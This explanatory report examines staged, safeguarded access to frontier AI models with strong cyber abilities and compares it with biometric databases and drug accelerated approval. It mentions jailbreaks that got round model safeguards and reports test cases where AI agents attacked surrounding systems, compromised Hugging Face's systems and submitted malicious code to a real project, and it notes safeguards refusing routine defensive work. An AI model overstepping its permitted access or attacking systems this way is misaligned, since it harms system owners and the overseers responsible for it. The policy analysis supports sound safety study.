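The last result is unfavourable, and the 1,000 hours are less reassuring than they sound. If every hour has the same chance of success, the rule of three makes them compatible with one success per 330 hours or so of skilled effort. Ten people working eight hours a day would reach that in a little over four days. Anthropic aimed to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough to detect before anyone used them widely, and didn't claim that the model was impossible to jailbreak. To help with detection, it began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days.

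### The order of 12 June

Three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The ban covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the ban an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

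The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which provides much of Anthropic's cloud computing. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, Amazon's report convinced officials that jailbreaks exposing the model's dangerous abilities were about to appear. The administration also worried that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse such models.

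Anthropic disputed that the report showed anything dangerous. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company later tested eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all could produce the same exploit demonstration. It warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases if applied across the industry.

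Anthropic has the stronger argument about the Amazon report. CyberScoop also found that the abilities the report described were not cutting-edge. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who reviewed an analysis of the research, said almost nobody in cybersecurity thought the order had a factual basis.

The broader worry was more reasonable. Anthropic expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually, and the UK institute had already made progress towards one. But a ban based on nationality was a poor remedy, because even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American attacker could have kept using the same technique.

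### How the models came back

On 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic by letter to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that the letter didn't change the restrictions on Fable 5, so Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. This order makes sense if the department relied on knowing who the users were, since a small group of approved organisations is easier to supervise than the general public.

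The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, to cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity to the government (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company didn't keep its commitments.

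Anthropic also trained a new classifier. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that it blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases. If exactly 1 percent of attempts got through and each was independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Anthropic says the answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. It also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The new classifier flags more harmless coding requests than the old one.

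If the original safeguards were already that strong, the order removed a well-protected model from the market for 18 days. Part of the problem was that nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak must be before a company or government should act. Anthropic is now drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it.

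The Amazon technique would score low on added ability because weaker models could do the same things. Under the proposal, Anthropic would immediately start countermeasures for the most severe jailbreaks, but it would not be required to withdraw a model at any score.

### The executive order on voluntary preview

Ten days before the Commerce Department's ban, President Trump had signed an order that set up a gentler process. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides how much cyber ability makes a model a "covered frontier model", using a classified set of tests. Officials had 60 days, until 1 August, to design a framework in which developers could choose to:

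- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to select those partners.

Keeping a threshold secret makes it harder for a developer to aim just below it, but also prevents the public from seeing whether officials have moved it or applied it equally to every company.

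The order also states that this part doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval for releasing AI models. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the framework "voluntary in form" but notes that it creates a substantial government system for reviewing models before release. Another clause leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. The Commerce Department could therefore use export controls against a released model, even though the preview process gave officials no power to block a release.

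### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol ready before the voluntary framework was in place. On 26 June, at the government's request, the company released the model to a small group of partners. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) puts the group at roughly 20 customers, all approved by the administration. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argues that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and defenders. The company accepted the limit as the best route to a broad release within weeks.

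OpenAI judged Sol to be below its Critical threshold for cyber ability. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack but didn't produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI also spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one chip for about 80 years, on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI's announcement didn't report how many jailbreaks the search found or how many remained after repairs.

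CAISI tested Sol as well, and OpenAI released it to everyone on 9 July. Quartz (2026) describes the release as approved by the administration. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), however, a White House official says "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model and to whom. A week earlier, Lutnick had said publicly that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

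Anthropic was under a legal order and OpenAI was not, so both descriptions can be accurate. But OpenAI received its request two weeks after the government took a rival's models off the market, and a company in that position might not feel free to refuse. Informal permission also makes it difficult to say what condition Sol met or who would be accountable if the decision proved wrong.

### Two levels of access for defenders

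On 10 August, OpenAI split its Daybreak programme for cyber defenders into two levels. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes Daybreak Blue as the starting point for most defenders. Daybreak Blue gives users Sol without the outer filters that screen cyber requests. Daybreak Red gives users models trained specifically for security work, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber.

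OpenAI measured how often each version responded to advanced requests, such as ones for help bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack.

| Version | Advanced cyber requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialist model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outer filters made almost no difference to these requests because Sol itself still refused them. The large increase in permission comes between Blue and Red.

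Applicants to both levels must verify their identity, secure their accounts, accept monitoring and limits on use, and sign legal statements about their work. These conditions concern who the applicants are and what they intend to do, unlike the performance thresholds in Utah's pilots.

Vetting users also does not prevent harmful actions that the model takes on its own, a risk OpenAI acknowledges for models with reduced safeguards. The company encourages Daybreak customers to have a separate automatic reviewer check risky actions and to keep security work away from the open internet.

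### Astra's release

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, after the August delays and two days after designating the model Critical in cybersecurity. The public version restricted advanced cyber work, which was initially available only to a small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue members due to get access later.

OpenAI's main evidence on misuse was that Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts in cyber jailbreak tests, while Sol refused 59 percent. If attempts were independent and the model's own refusals were the only defense, an attacker making ten attempts would succeed at least once 59 percent of the time with Astra and 99.5 percent of the time with Sol. The outer classifiers are meant to catch many of the attempts that the model doesn't refuse.

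The comparison with Sol probably overstates Astra's advantage. OpenAI explains in Astra's system card that attacking models wrote the prompts for its fixed jailbreak tests to defeat earlier GPT models, so it expected the earlier models to do badly. Astra's score is more convincing, because half the prompts came from an attacker whose work OpenAI had kept out of the training data.

On the risk of the model acting on its own, OpenAI cited its "honeypot" (trap) tests, in which Sol tried to attack surrounding systems 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. The tests recreated conditions from the incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's systems during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI had also used lessons from that incident to prepare Astra, so the perfect score may not carry over to less familiar situations. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card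 that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in all settings.

A broader test supports the claim that Astra behaves better than Sol, though by a smaller margin. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards' monitors could interrupt ordinary users' legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A ChatGPT user might be asked to review a flagged action, while a task running through the API would stop.

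### What has opened since

OpenAI widened Astra's uses quickly. On 29 September, 26 days after the release, it added an appendix to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. On 5 November, it introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a specialist security model for members of Daybreak. OpenAI trained it to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the limits that researchers set.

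Anthropic has moved from inviting partners to accepting applications. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams can apply through its Cyber Verification Program for access to Mythos 5.2, Mythos 5.1, and advanced cyber functions in Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Life scientists have a similar programme. The general public gets Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with safeguards on risky subjects.

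Anthropic has loosened its data retention requirement. In June, it required 30 days of retention for all traffic on models of this class, but it now plans to let customers run automated safety monitoring on their own systems instead. Until this is available, some vetted members of the Cyber Verification Program who were already exempt from data retention can keep that exemption while using Mythos 5.2.

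### Objections to selective access

Some critics object that staged access lets AI companies decide who benefits. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. It adds that selective access lets the companies make money from models they consider too dangerous to sell openly. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which already have ample resources for security.

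Anthropic replies that it chose partners by how many people an attack on their software could harm. This favours large suppliers, because a flaw in a widely used operating system could harm more people than one in a small firm's website. But Anthropic also estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need access to such tools. The roughly 200 partners in June were at most one in a thousand of them.

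Programmes that anyone can apply to are fairer than private invitations, but cost can still exclude people. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for those who protect essential services.

The objection remains even when the government helps choose who gets access. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, complained that officials were deciding company by company who got the newest models, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Anthropic also wants a process set out in law, though it thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

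Another objection is that a delay gains little time, because rivals soon catch up. Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI announced on 26 June that Sol was already competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, one of the tests later used on Astra, while using about a third as much output text. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to its first partners less than three months earlier. However, one test doesn't show that the two models are equally dangerous.

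Defenders can still do a lot in three months if they repair what they find. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and patching flaws. Suppose partners find 10,000 serious flaws and can repair 2,000 a month. They could fix 6,000 during a three-month lead, and finding another 10,000 wouldn't raise that number. The benefit of a delay therefore depends heavily on help with repairs, which Anthropic says it is starting to provide.

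Cyber defenders object that the restrictions block their work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many have encountered high refusal rates across the leading models, and security professionals complained that Fable 5 blocked routine defensive tasks. Both companies admit that their safeguards stop some legitimate work.

OpenAI's figures suggest that the restrictions burden some defenders more than others. Daybreak Blue is meant to support code review, malware analysis and patch checking, which is what most defenders need. A researcher who has to prove that a flaw is exploitable gets almost no help from Blue and has to qualify for Red. A criminal would also ask for a working attack, and a classifier often can't tell the researcher from the criminal by the request alone. Checking identities is a reasonable response, provided approval is fast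 enough for small teams as well as large companies.

### Whether access only went up

The June order left Anthropic's two newest models with no customers within three days of launch, and OpenAI held Astra back when it found evidence of greater danger. These events don't fit the sceptics' prediction that permissions only expand.

There is weaker evidence that permissions shrink after a real failure. The June withdrawal was a large response to a jailbreak that gave users little they couldn't get elsewhere. A much more serious failure came in July, when Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during the UK institute's test. Glasswing partners also use the model without the usual cyber safeguards, so the result was relevant to their access. Anthropic's list of changes to Mythos access shows no suspension or reduction after the test, though the company did introduce Mythos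 5.1, which attacked far less often in the institute's later simulations.

Neither company clearly lowered a numerical threshold to let a model through, partly because the important conditions had no numbers. Anthropic required safeguards that were "strong enough", and OpenAI worked out what a Critical model needed while Astra was waiting for release. A company that writes the standard and judges the model against it in the same few weeks can easily make the two match. The exemption from data retention is a small but clearer example, because it waived a condition before the replacement was ready.

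Access mostly spread through announced steps to identified groups, not through function creep. The always-on agents come closest to an exception, since they gave Astra more autonomy less than four weeks after its release. OpenAI at least documented the change, and it monitors the model's actions during tool use.

In June, regaining permission took far more evidence than losing it. The government shut out foreign users with a letter that, by Anthropic's account, gave no technical details. To restore full access to both models, the company needed 18 days of talks, a new classifier, government testing and continuing commitments. Permission was therefore easier to withdraw than to expand, but this depended on officials willing to use export controls in a new way.

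## Biometric databases: how permitted uses spread

Staged access to AI models is too new to show what happens to a permission over ten or twenty years. Governments have kept searchable databases of fingerprints, faces and DNA for much longer. Some of the laws governing these databases allow a new use once the technology is good enough, while others add new uses without any such test.

### Fingerprints and faces in the Schengen Information System

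European countries use the Schengen Information System (SIS) to share alerts about wanted or missing people, people they have refused entry, and stolen property. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1987/2006* (2006) provided the legal basis for its second version. Article 22 at first let officers use fingerprints only to confirm the identity of someone they had already found by searching for a name or other text. Article 22(c) would also let them use fingerprints to identify someone, as soon as this became technically possible. A Council decision of 2007 contained the same clause for police alerts.

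A European Parliament summary calls a search one-to-one if it compares a person's prints with one stored set, and one-to-many if it compares them with many. One-to-many searches are far more likely to produce a false match. If two unrelated sets of prints have a one-in-a-million chance of matching by mistake, a search through 100,000 stored sets has about a 10 percent chance of producing a false match.

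Before one-to-many searches could start, the European Commission had to report on the "availability and readiness" of the technology and consult the European Parliament. The Commission presented the report in February 2016, with the stated objective "to confirm that fingerprint identification technology is available and ready". It pointed to the EU's visa and asylum databases, which already used such searches. The new searches began in March 2018, more than 11 years after the regulation.

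The second version of SIS went live only in 2013, so the long wait doesn't show that the condition was strict. The clause set no maximum error rate, and the Parliament could give an opinion on the change but not block it. The Commission, which was responsible for the system, also wrote the report on whether it was ready. Still, police had used automated fingerprint searches for decades, so a favourable report was probably correct.

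Two regulations adopted in 2018 apply the same approach to facial images, in Article 33(4) of Regulation 2018/1861 on border checks and Article 43(4) of Regulation 2018/1862 on police cooperation. Officers may use these images to identify people at regular border crossing points once this is technically possible and highly reliable. The Commission must first report on the technology's readiness and reliability. This condition is stricter than the one for fingerprints, but it still sets no numerical threshold.

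Once facial searches start at border crossings, these articles also give the Commission the power to propose other circumstances in which officers may use such searches, subject to objections from the Parliament or the Council. The Commission gains this power whether or not the searches work well.

The Commission's research service examined the technology in *Study on Face Identification Technology* (Galbally, Ferrara and colleagues, 2019), but this was scientific advice, not the report the law requires. The renewed SIS went live in March 2023 with more kinds of biometric search, such as palm prints, but without identification by face.

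### Virginia's 98 percent rule

In 2021, Virginia barred local and campus police from buying or using facial recognition unless a statute expressly allowed it. Legislators lifted the ban a year later, according to AP's *Virginia lifts ban on police facial recognition technology* (2022). Biometric Update's *Virginia facial recognition ban a signature away from being banned* cites reporting that six lobbyists hired by Clearview AI, which sells face searches to police, helped get the ban lifted.

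The new law listed 14 permitted purposes, from identifying suspects to finding missing people, and banned real-time tracking in public. Its performance condition, in the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses*, limited police to algorithms that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, had tested. An algorithm needed a true positive rate of at least 98 percent on one or more relevant sets of photographs, and "minimal performance variations" across race, skin tone, ethnicity and gender.

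A true positive is a correct match between two photographs of the same person, so the 98 percent figure measures how often the algorithm finds someone who is in the database. It doesn't measure how often the algorithm wrongly matches an innocent person when the right one is missing from the database, which is the error most likely to lead to a wrongful arrest. The condition on demographic differences could have covered such errors, but the law didn't define "minimal" or say which errors to compare.

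Some descriptions make Virginia's rule sound stricter than it was. Biometric Update describes a maximum error rate of 2 percent regardless of demographic group, but the statute required a true positive rate of 98 percent on at least one dataset. *Virginia's Facial Recognition Technology Bill Gives Local Law Enforcement Too Much Leeway*, a legal critique, argues that this shortcoming could harm people of color the most.

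The state's purchasing office asked for more datasets than the statute did. According to the Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025), every approved algorithm had reached 98 percent on at least five datasets in NIST's one-to-one tests, or on three in its one-to-many tests. An algorithm could therefore qualify on one-to-one comparisons alone, the kind a passport gate makes. A detective with a photograph of an unknown suspect needs a one-to-many search. For one-to-many tests, the approval list used the share of searches that ranked the right person first, with no minimum similarity score. Such a search always returns somebody, so this measure can't penalise false matches.

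NIST also tests algorithms on its own photographs, not on the blurred camera images a police force collects. The tested version may not be the one in use. The Virginia State Police (2024) reported that their supplier updated its algorithms automatically during routine maintenance. The purchasing office told police to confirm with the supplier that they were running an approved version, and suppliers had to provide new test results every year.

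The permission led to very little reported use. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) found that no police department had reported using the technology in 2023 or 2024. In a follow-up survey, 151 of 154 departments said they hadn't used it, most often because they lacked money or had never considered it. The other three had used it but not reported it, and two of them said nothing in order to protect ongoing investigations. The State Police stopped using their facial recognition product in March 2024.

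The *2026 Legislative Update* (2026) from the Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council lists the whole act as expiring on 1 July 2026, a date legislators had written into it. For campus police, the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* then reverted to the 2021 restriction. The State Police section had no 2021 version, so the expiry appears to have removed that force's accuracy rule without replacing it with a ban.

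### Eurodac, and what counts as function creep

Eurodac, the EU's asylum fingerprint database, has grown without any comparable performance condition. A regulation of 2000 created it to help decide which country was responsible for an asylum claim. Officials took fingerprints from people aged 14 or over who had applied for asylum or crossed a border irregularly. A match would show, for example, that someone applying in Germany had already given fingerprints in Italy.

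In 2013, EU legislators let police and Europol, the EU's police agency, search Eurodac to investigate terrorism and other serious crimes. Police had to check certain other databases first and have reasonable grounds to think the search would help. Peter Hustinx, then the European Data Protection Supervisor, had objected that governments shouldn't use data for a new purpose just because they already had it. Supporters could reply that a murderer's fingerprints might be in Eurodac and nowhere else. Neither argument depends on how accurately Eurodac matched fingerprints.

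The 2024 version of the law, which applied from June 2026, added facial images and lowered the minimum age from 14 to six. It also made controlling irregular migration and returning people to their home countries a larger part of the database's purpose. When the Commission first proposed the lower age, it cited research suggesting that fingerprints from children as young as six could be matched reliably if officials took them carefully. This research made the expansion feasible, but governments wanted it because of the large number of arrivals in 2015 and because they wanted to track people who moved between countries.

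In *The concept of function creep* (2021), Bert-Jaap Koops, a Dutch scholar of law and technology, defines function creep as a change in what a data-processing system properly does that transforms the system without people quite noticing. The change is open to challenge partly because nobody has treated it as a transformation that needs debate. People often use the term more broadly, for any expansion of a system beyond its original purpose, but that would also cover useful innovation.

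By this definition, Eurodac is a mixed case. The Parliament and member states debated each change openly. But each debate started from the database as it then was, and adding faces to a database that police can already use is easier to accept than building one from nothing. In 2000, few supporters of a tool for allocating asylum claims would have thought they were approving a system that could help police investigate six-year-olds' relatives or help officials deport them.

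Koops's distinction also separates function creep from the Schengen clauses, because the 2006 regulation announced fingerprint identification more than 11 years before it began, so people had notice of the new use. Such a clause can still make expansion easier. Legislators decide whether a use is desirable long before anyone can see its effects, so the only question left when the technology is ready is whether it works.

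### The UK match threshold that lasted a month

British police can compare a photograph of an unknown suspect with about 19 million custody images, the pictures that police take of people they detain. They run around 25,000 of these searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The algorithm gives each stored face a similarity score and shows the officer the faces that meet a threshold. A lower threshold finds more real suspects but also produces more false matches.

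The best figures on this trade-off come from the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which tested the algorithm on photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images. The false-match columns give the share of searches that returned a match even though the person wasn't in the database.

| Threshold | Right person found | False matches, all searches | False matches, Black women | False matches, white women |
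|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

At a threshold of 0.80, a search with a Black woman's photograph was about 100 times as likely to produce a false match as one with a white woman's. At lower thresholds, this ratio was smaller but the gap in percentage points was larger. The person at risk is usually someone in the database who looks like the person in the submitted photograph, and most often the two belong to the same demographic group.

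These results also show how much Virginia's figure of 98 percent could leave out. At 0.80, the algorithm found the right person at least 98.6 percent of the time for every combination of ethnicity and gender in the test, so it would look accurate and fair to anyone who counted only true positives.

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, from an earlier stage of the laboratory's work. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* describes their response, using documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold to a level that greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

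The fall from 56 to 14 percent doesn't measure how many real suspects police lost. If 15 percent of searches were for someone in the database, and the higher threshold missed 8 percent of them, as the 0.90 setting did in the laboratory, it would find the right person in about 14 percent of all searches. On those assumptions, nearly three quarters of the searches with possible matches at the old threshold had produced only wrong people, and almost all the matches lost at the higher threshold came from those searches. But police photographs are often much worse than the laboratory's, which lowers the scores of correct matches too. If most of the old matches were correct, the higher threshold lost most of the suspects. Police could have found out by checking a sample of the lost leads before they reversed the change.

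The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold police now use. But the Home Office had written that, at the operational setting, the algorithm finds the right person in over 99 percent of searches where that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, the algorithm reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower. If the Home Office took its figure from those results, police were using a setting that returned a false match in at least 9.9 percent of the laboratory's searches for Black women who weren't in the database. The rate in police searches could differ, because the police database is about 100 times larger than the laboratory's.

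### What officials said, and what inspectors found

The Home Office's main defence was that a trained operator and an investigator both check every possible match, and police always look for other evidence before acting. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knows how many people police questioned by mistake. The Home Office had also bought a new algorithm that could run without significant demographic differences, and planned to test it in early 2026. It asked the police inspectorate to investigate.

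The data protection regulator, the ICO, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, more than a year after police chiefs did. In the *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report* (Preston, Lowe and colleagues), elected police commissioners called the bias "concerning" and criticised how police had put the technology into use.

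The inspectorate's report, published in November 2026, weakens the Home Office's defence of the lower threshold, which depended on human checks. Those checks took place but were unreliable. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the Guardian's account of the findings. Some investigators didn't know that a match was a lead, not evidence, and some didn't make enough further enquiries before acting. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the search results. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

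A week before the inspectors' report, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promised new law, safeguards for fair and safe use, and an independent watchdog. These plans could make it harder for police to change a threshold quietly, if the watchdog can see the setting and object to it. In the meantime, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the data protection regulator has asked forces to follow its recommendations on data governance.

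The police chiefs had a reasonable argument for a lower threshold in some cases. A false lead wastes an investigator's time and may put an innocent person through an unpleasant interview, while a missed lead could leave a rapist free. But that argument supports a lower threshold only for the most serious crimes, and the council restored the old setting for every search.

### How Britain shrank its DNA database

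Britain has also made one of the largest known reductions in a police biometric database, after first expanding what police could collect and keep. Police originally had to destroy the DNA of suspects who were acquitted. In 2000, two cases became notorious because this rule had threatened to exclude DNA evidence against men accused of rape and murder. Parliament changed the law in 2001 to let police keep DNA and fingerprints from people who had been acquitted, and in 2003 it let them take DNA from most people they arrested.

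Two people from Sheffield challenged the police's power to keep fingerprints and DNA from people who had not been convicted. A court had acquitted S., a boy arrested at 11 for attempted robbery, and prosecutors had dropped a harassment case against Michael Marper. The British courts ruled against both. In December 2008, in *S and Marper v United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that Britain had violated their right to private life. It objected to a "blanket and indiscriminate" power that took no account of the seriousness of the suspected offence or the suspect's age.

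The Labour government first responded with a law that would have let police keep most unconvicted adults' profiles for six years. It never came into force, because Labour lost the 2010 election to parties that had campaigned for stricter limits. The new coalition's Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 required police to delete the profiles of most people without a conviction. If police had charged someone with a serious offence, they could keep the profile for three years, and a court could add two more. The main rules took effect in October 2013.

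By then, officials had removed about 1.77 million DNA profiles, roughly a quarter of the database, and 1.67 million fingerprint records. They had also destroyed 7.75 million biological samples, which contained far more information than the profiles.

Police wanted to keep the profiles because DNA matching worked very well, and no failed test prompted the reduction. It required a court outside the national government's control, an election and a new statute, and took almost five years from the judgment.

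Retention rules have moved in both directions since. In 2019, Parliament let police keep an unconvicted person's biometrics on national security grounds for up to five years at a time, instead of two. The European court ruled against the United Kingdom again in 2020. In that case, *Gaughran v United Kingdom*, police had indefinitely kept the DNA profile, fingerprints and photograph of a man from Northern Ireland after a drink-driving conviction. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then gave counter-terrorism police more scope to keep the biometrics of people with foreign convictions.

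The 2012 act also left out custody photographs. A High Court judgment that year found that London's police had unlawfully kept photographs of people who were never convicted, but no mass deletion followed like the one for DNA profiles. Many innocent people whose DNA profiles had been destroyed could still be searched for by face. In November 2026, the inspectors found that police still held custody images they should have deleted.

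### Tests, politics and the signs of a ratchet

Most of these expansions came from new political or operational demands, including the one in Virginia that had a numerical test attached.

| Expansion | Who or what prompted it | Did a performance test open it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint searches in SIS, 2018 | The 2006 regulation and the Commission's report | Yes, but with no pass mark |
| Police facial recognition in Virginia, 2022 | Legislators who wanted to lift the ban | Partly; each algorithm then had to reach 98% |
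| Police searches of Eurodac, 2013 | Demands for help against terrorism and serious crime | No |
| Faces and younger children in Eurodac, 2024 | A new migration policy | No |
| Keeping DNA after acquittal in Britain, 2001 | Two prominent criminal cases | No |
| Return to the lower UK match threshold, 2024 | Police forces that wanted more leads | No; a test had just found bias |

The British match threshold comes closest to a ratchet. A known failure led to a higher threshold, but police chiefs reversed the change as soon as it reduced the number of leads, before they had a better algorithm. The British case is stronger than Anthropic's changes to its research thresholds because the police had measurements of the harm and of how much the higher threshold reduced it.

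Eurodac's growth is an example of a different sign, the spread of data to new purposes and people. A good record of matching asylum seekers' fingerprints is little help in deciding whether police should search those prints. The Schengen clauses carry a related risk, because once facial searches begin at borders, the Commission would be allowed to propose others.

Virginia is the clearest exception. Its permission ended on a fixed date without anyone having to prove harm, and continuing it would have required a new vote. Letting it end was probably easier because almost no department depended on it. British police, by contrast, were running thousands of facial searches a month when they learned of the bias, and they kept the higher threshold for about a month.

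## Drug approvals: permission before full proof

Drug regulators have a set procedure for what happens when a product does badly in a test, which British police chiefs lacked for their face-matching algorithm. Regulators let some medicines onto the market on early evidence, require the maker to run a further trial, and can remove the medicine if that trial fails. The US FDA has worked this way since 1992, so the record covers hundreds of early approvals, including many for drugs that later disappointed.

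### Approval on a substitute measure

The FDA's accelerated approval began as a response to the AIDS crisis, when patients were dying before long trials could finish. It is meant for serious conditions with few existing treatments, and it has four steps:

1. The maker measures a drug's effect on a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour size, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients.
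2. If the FDA accepts this evidence, doctors can start prescribing the drug.
3. The maker runs a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients live longer, feel better or function better.
4. If they do, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If they don't, the maker can withdraw the drug or the FDA can revoke the approval.

Each approval covers one use of a drug, called an indication. A drug can therefore lose its approval for breast cancer but keep it for lung cancer.

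Cancer trials mostly use three measures. Response rate is the share of patients whose tumours shrink, which doctors can see within months. Progression-free survival is how long patients live without their cancer growing. Overall survival is how long they live, and it takes the longest to measure. The first two are surrogates for the third.

A surrogate can mislead because it captures a drug's benefits but usually misses its harms. Suppose a drug slows tumours enough to prevent five deaths among 100 patients, but its side effects kill another five. Scans would show the tumours slowing, but just as many patients would die as without the drug. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) reports that the cancer drug Avastin failed in breast cancer for a similar reason.

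The European Union has a comparable permission, the conditional marketing authorisation. According to EUPATI's *Non-standard marketing authorisations*, it lasts one year and can be renewed annually, and the company must complete further studies by set deadlines. Unlike an American accelerated approval, which continues until someone ends it, the European authorisation lapses unless the authorities renew it.

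### How many approvals survive

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) reports 129 pairs of cancer drugs and indications that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2023. For 46 of these, more than five years had passed, long enough for a confirmatory trial. The FDA had converted 29 of the 46 (63 percent) to regular approval, but only 20 (43 percent) had been shown to improve survival or quality of life. At least nine conversions were therefore for drugs that had not been shown to improve either.

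The FDA often accepted another surrogate as confirmation. Of the 48 conversions in the study, 19 relied on overall survival, 21 on progression-free survival and seven on response rate, sometimes combined with duration of response. The remaining conversion went ahead despite a negative trial.

These decisions are partly defensible because patients in the comparison group of many cancer trials may switch to the new drug once their tumours grow, which makes a real survival gain harder to detect. Switching explains why a benefit might be missing from the data, but it can't show that any particular drug has one. Cliff warned in AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) that the FDA gives up much of its leverage at conversion, because it then becomes harder to get further trials finished or to withdraw the drug.

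Three other counts are broadly similar. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) followed 90 cancer indications in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*. Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* covers all diseases up to 2024, and *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* extends to 2025.

| Study | Approvals covered | Converted | Withdrawn | Still pending |
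|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 46 for cancer, 2013–2017 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Naci and colleagues | 90 for cancer, 2012–2020 | 57% | 18% | 26% |
| Friends of Cancer Research | 344 for all diseases, 1992–2024 | 55% | 13% | 32% |
| *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes* | All diseases, 1992–2025 | 60% | 14% | 26% |

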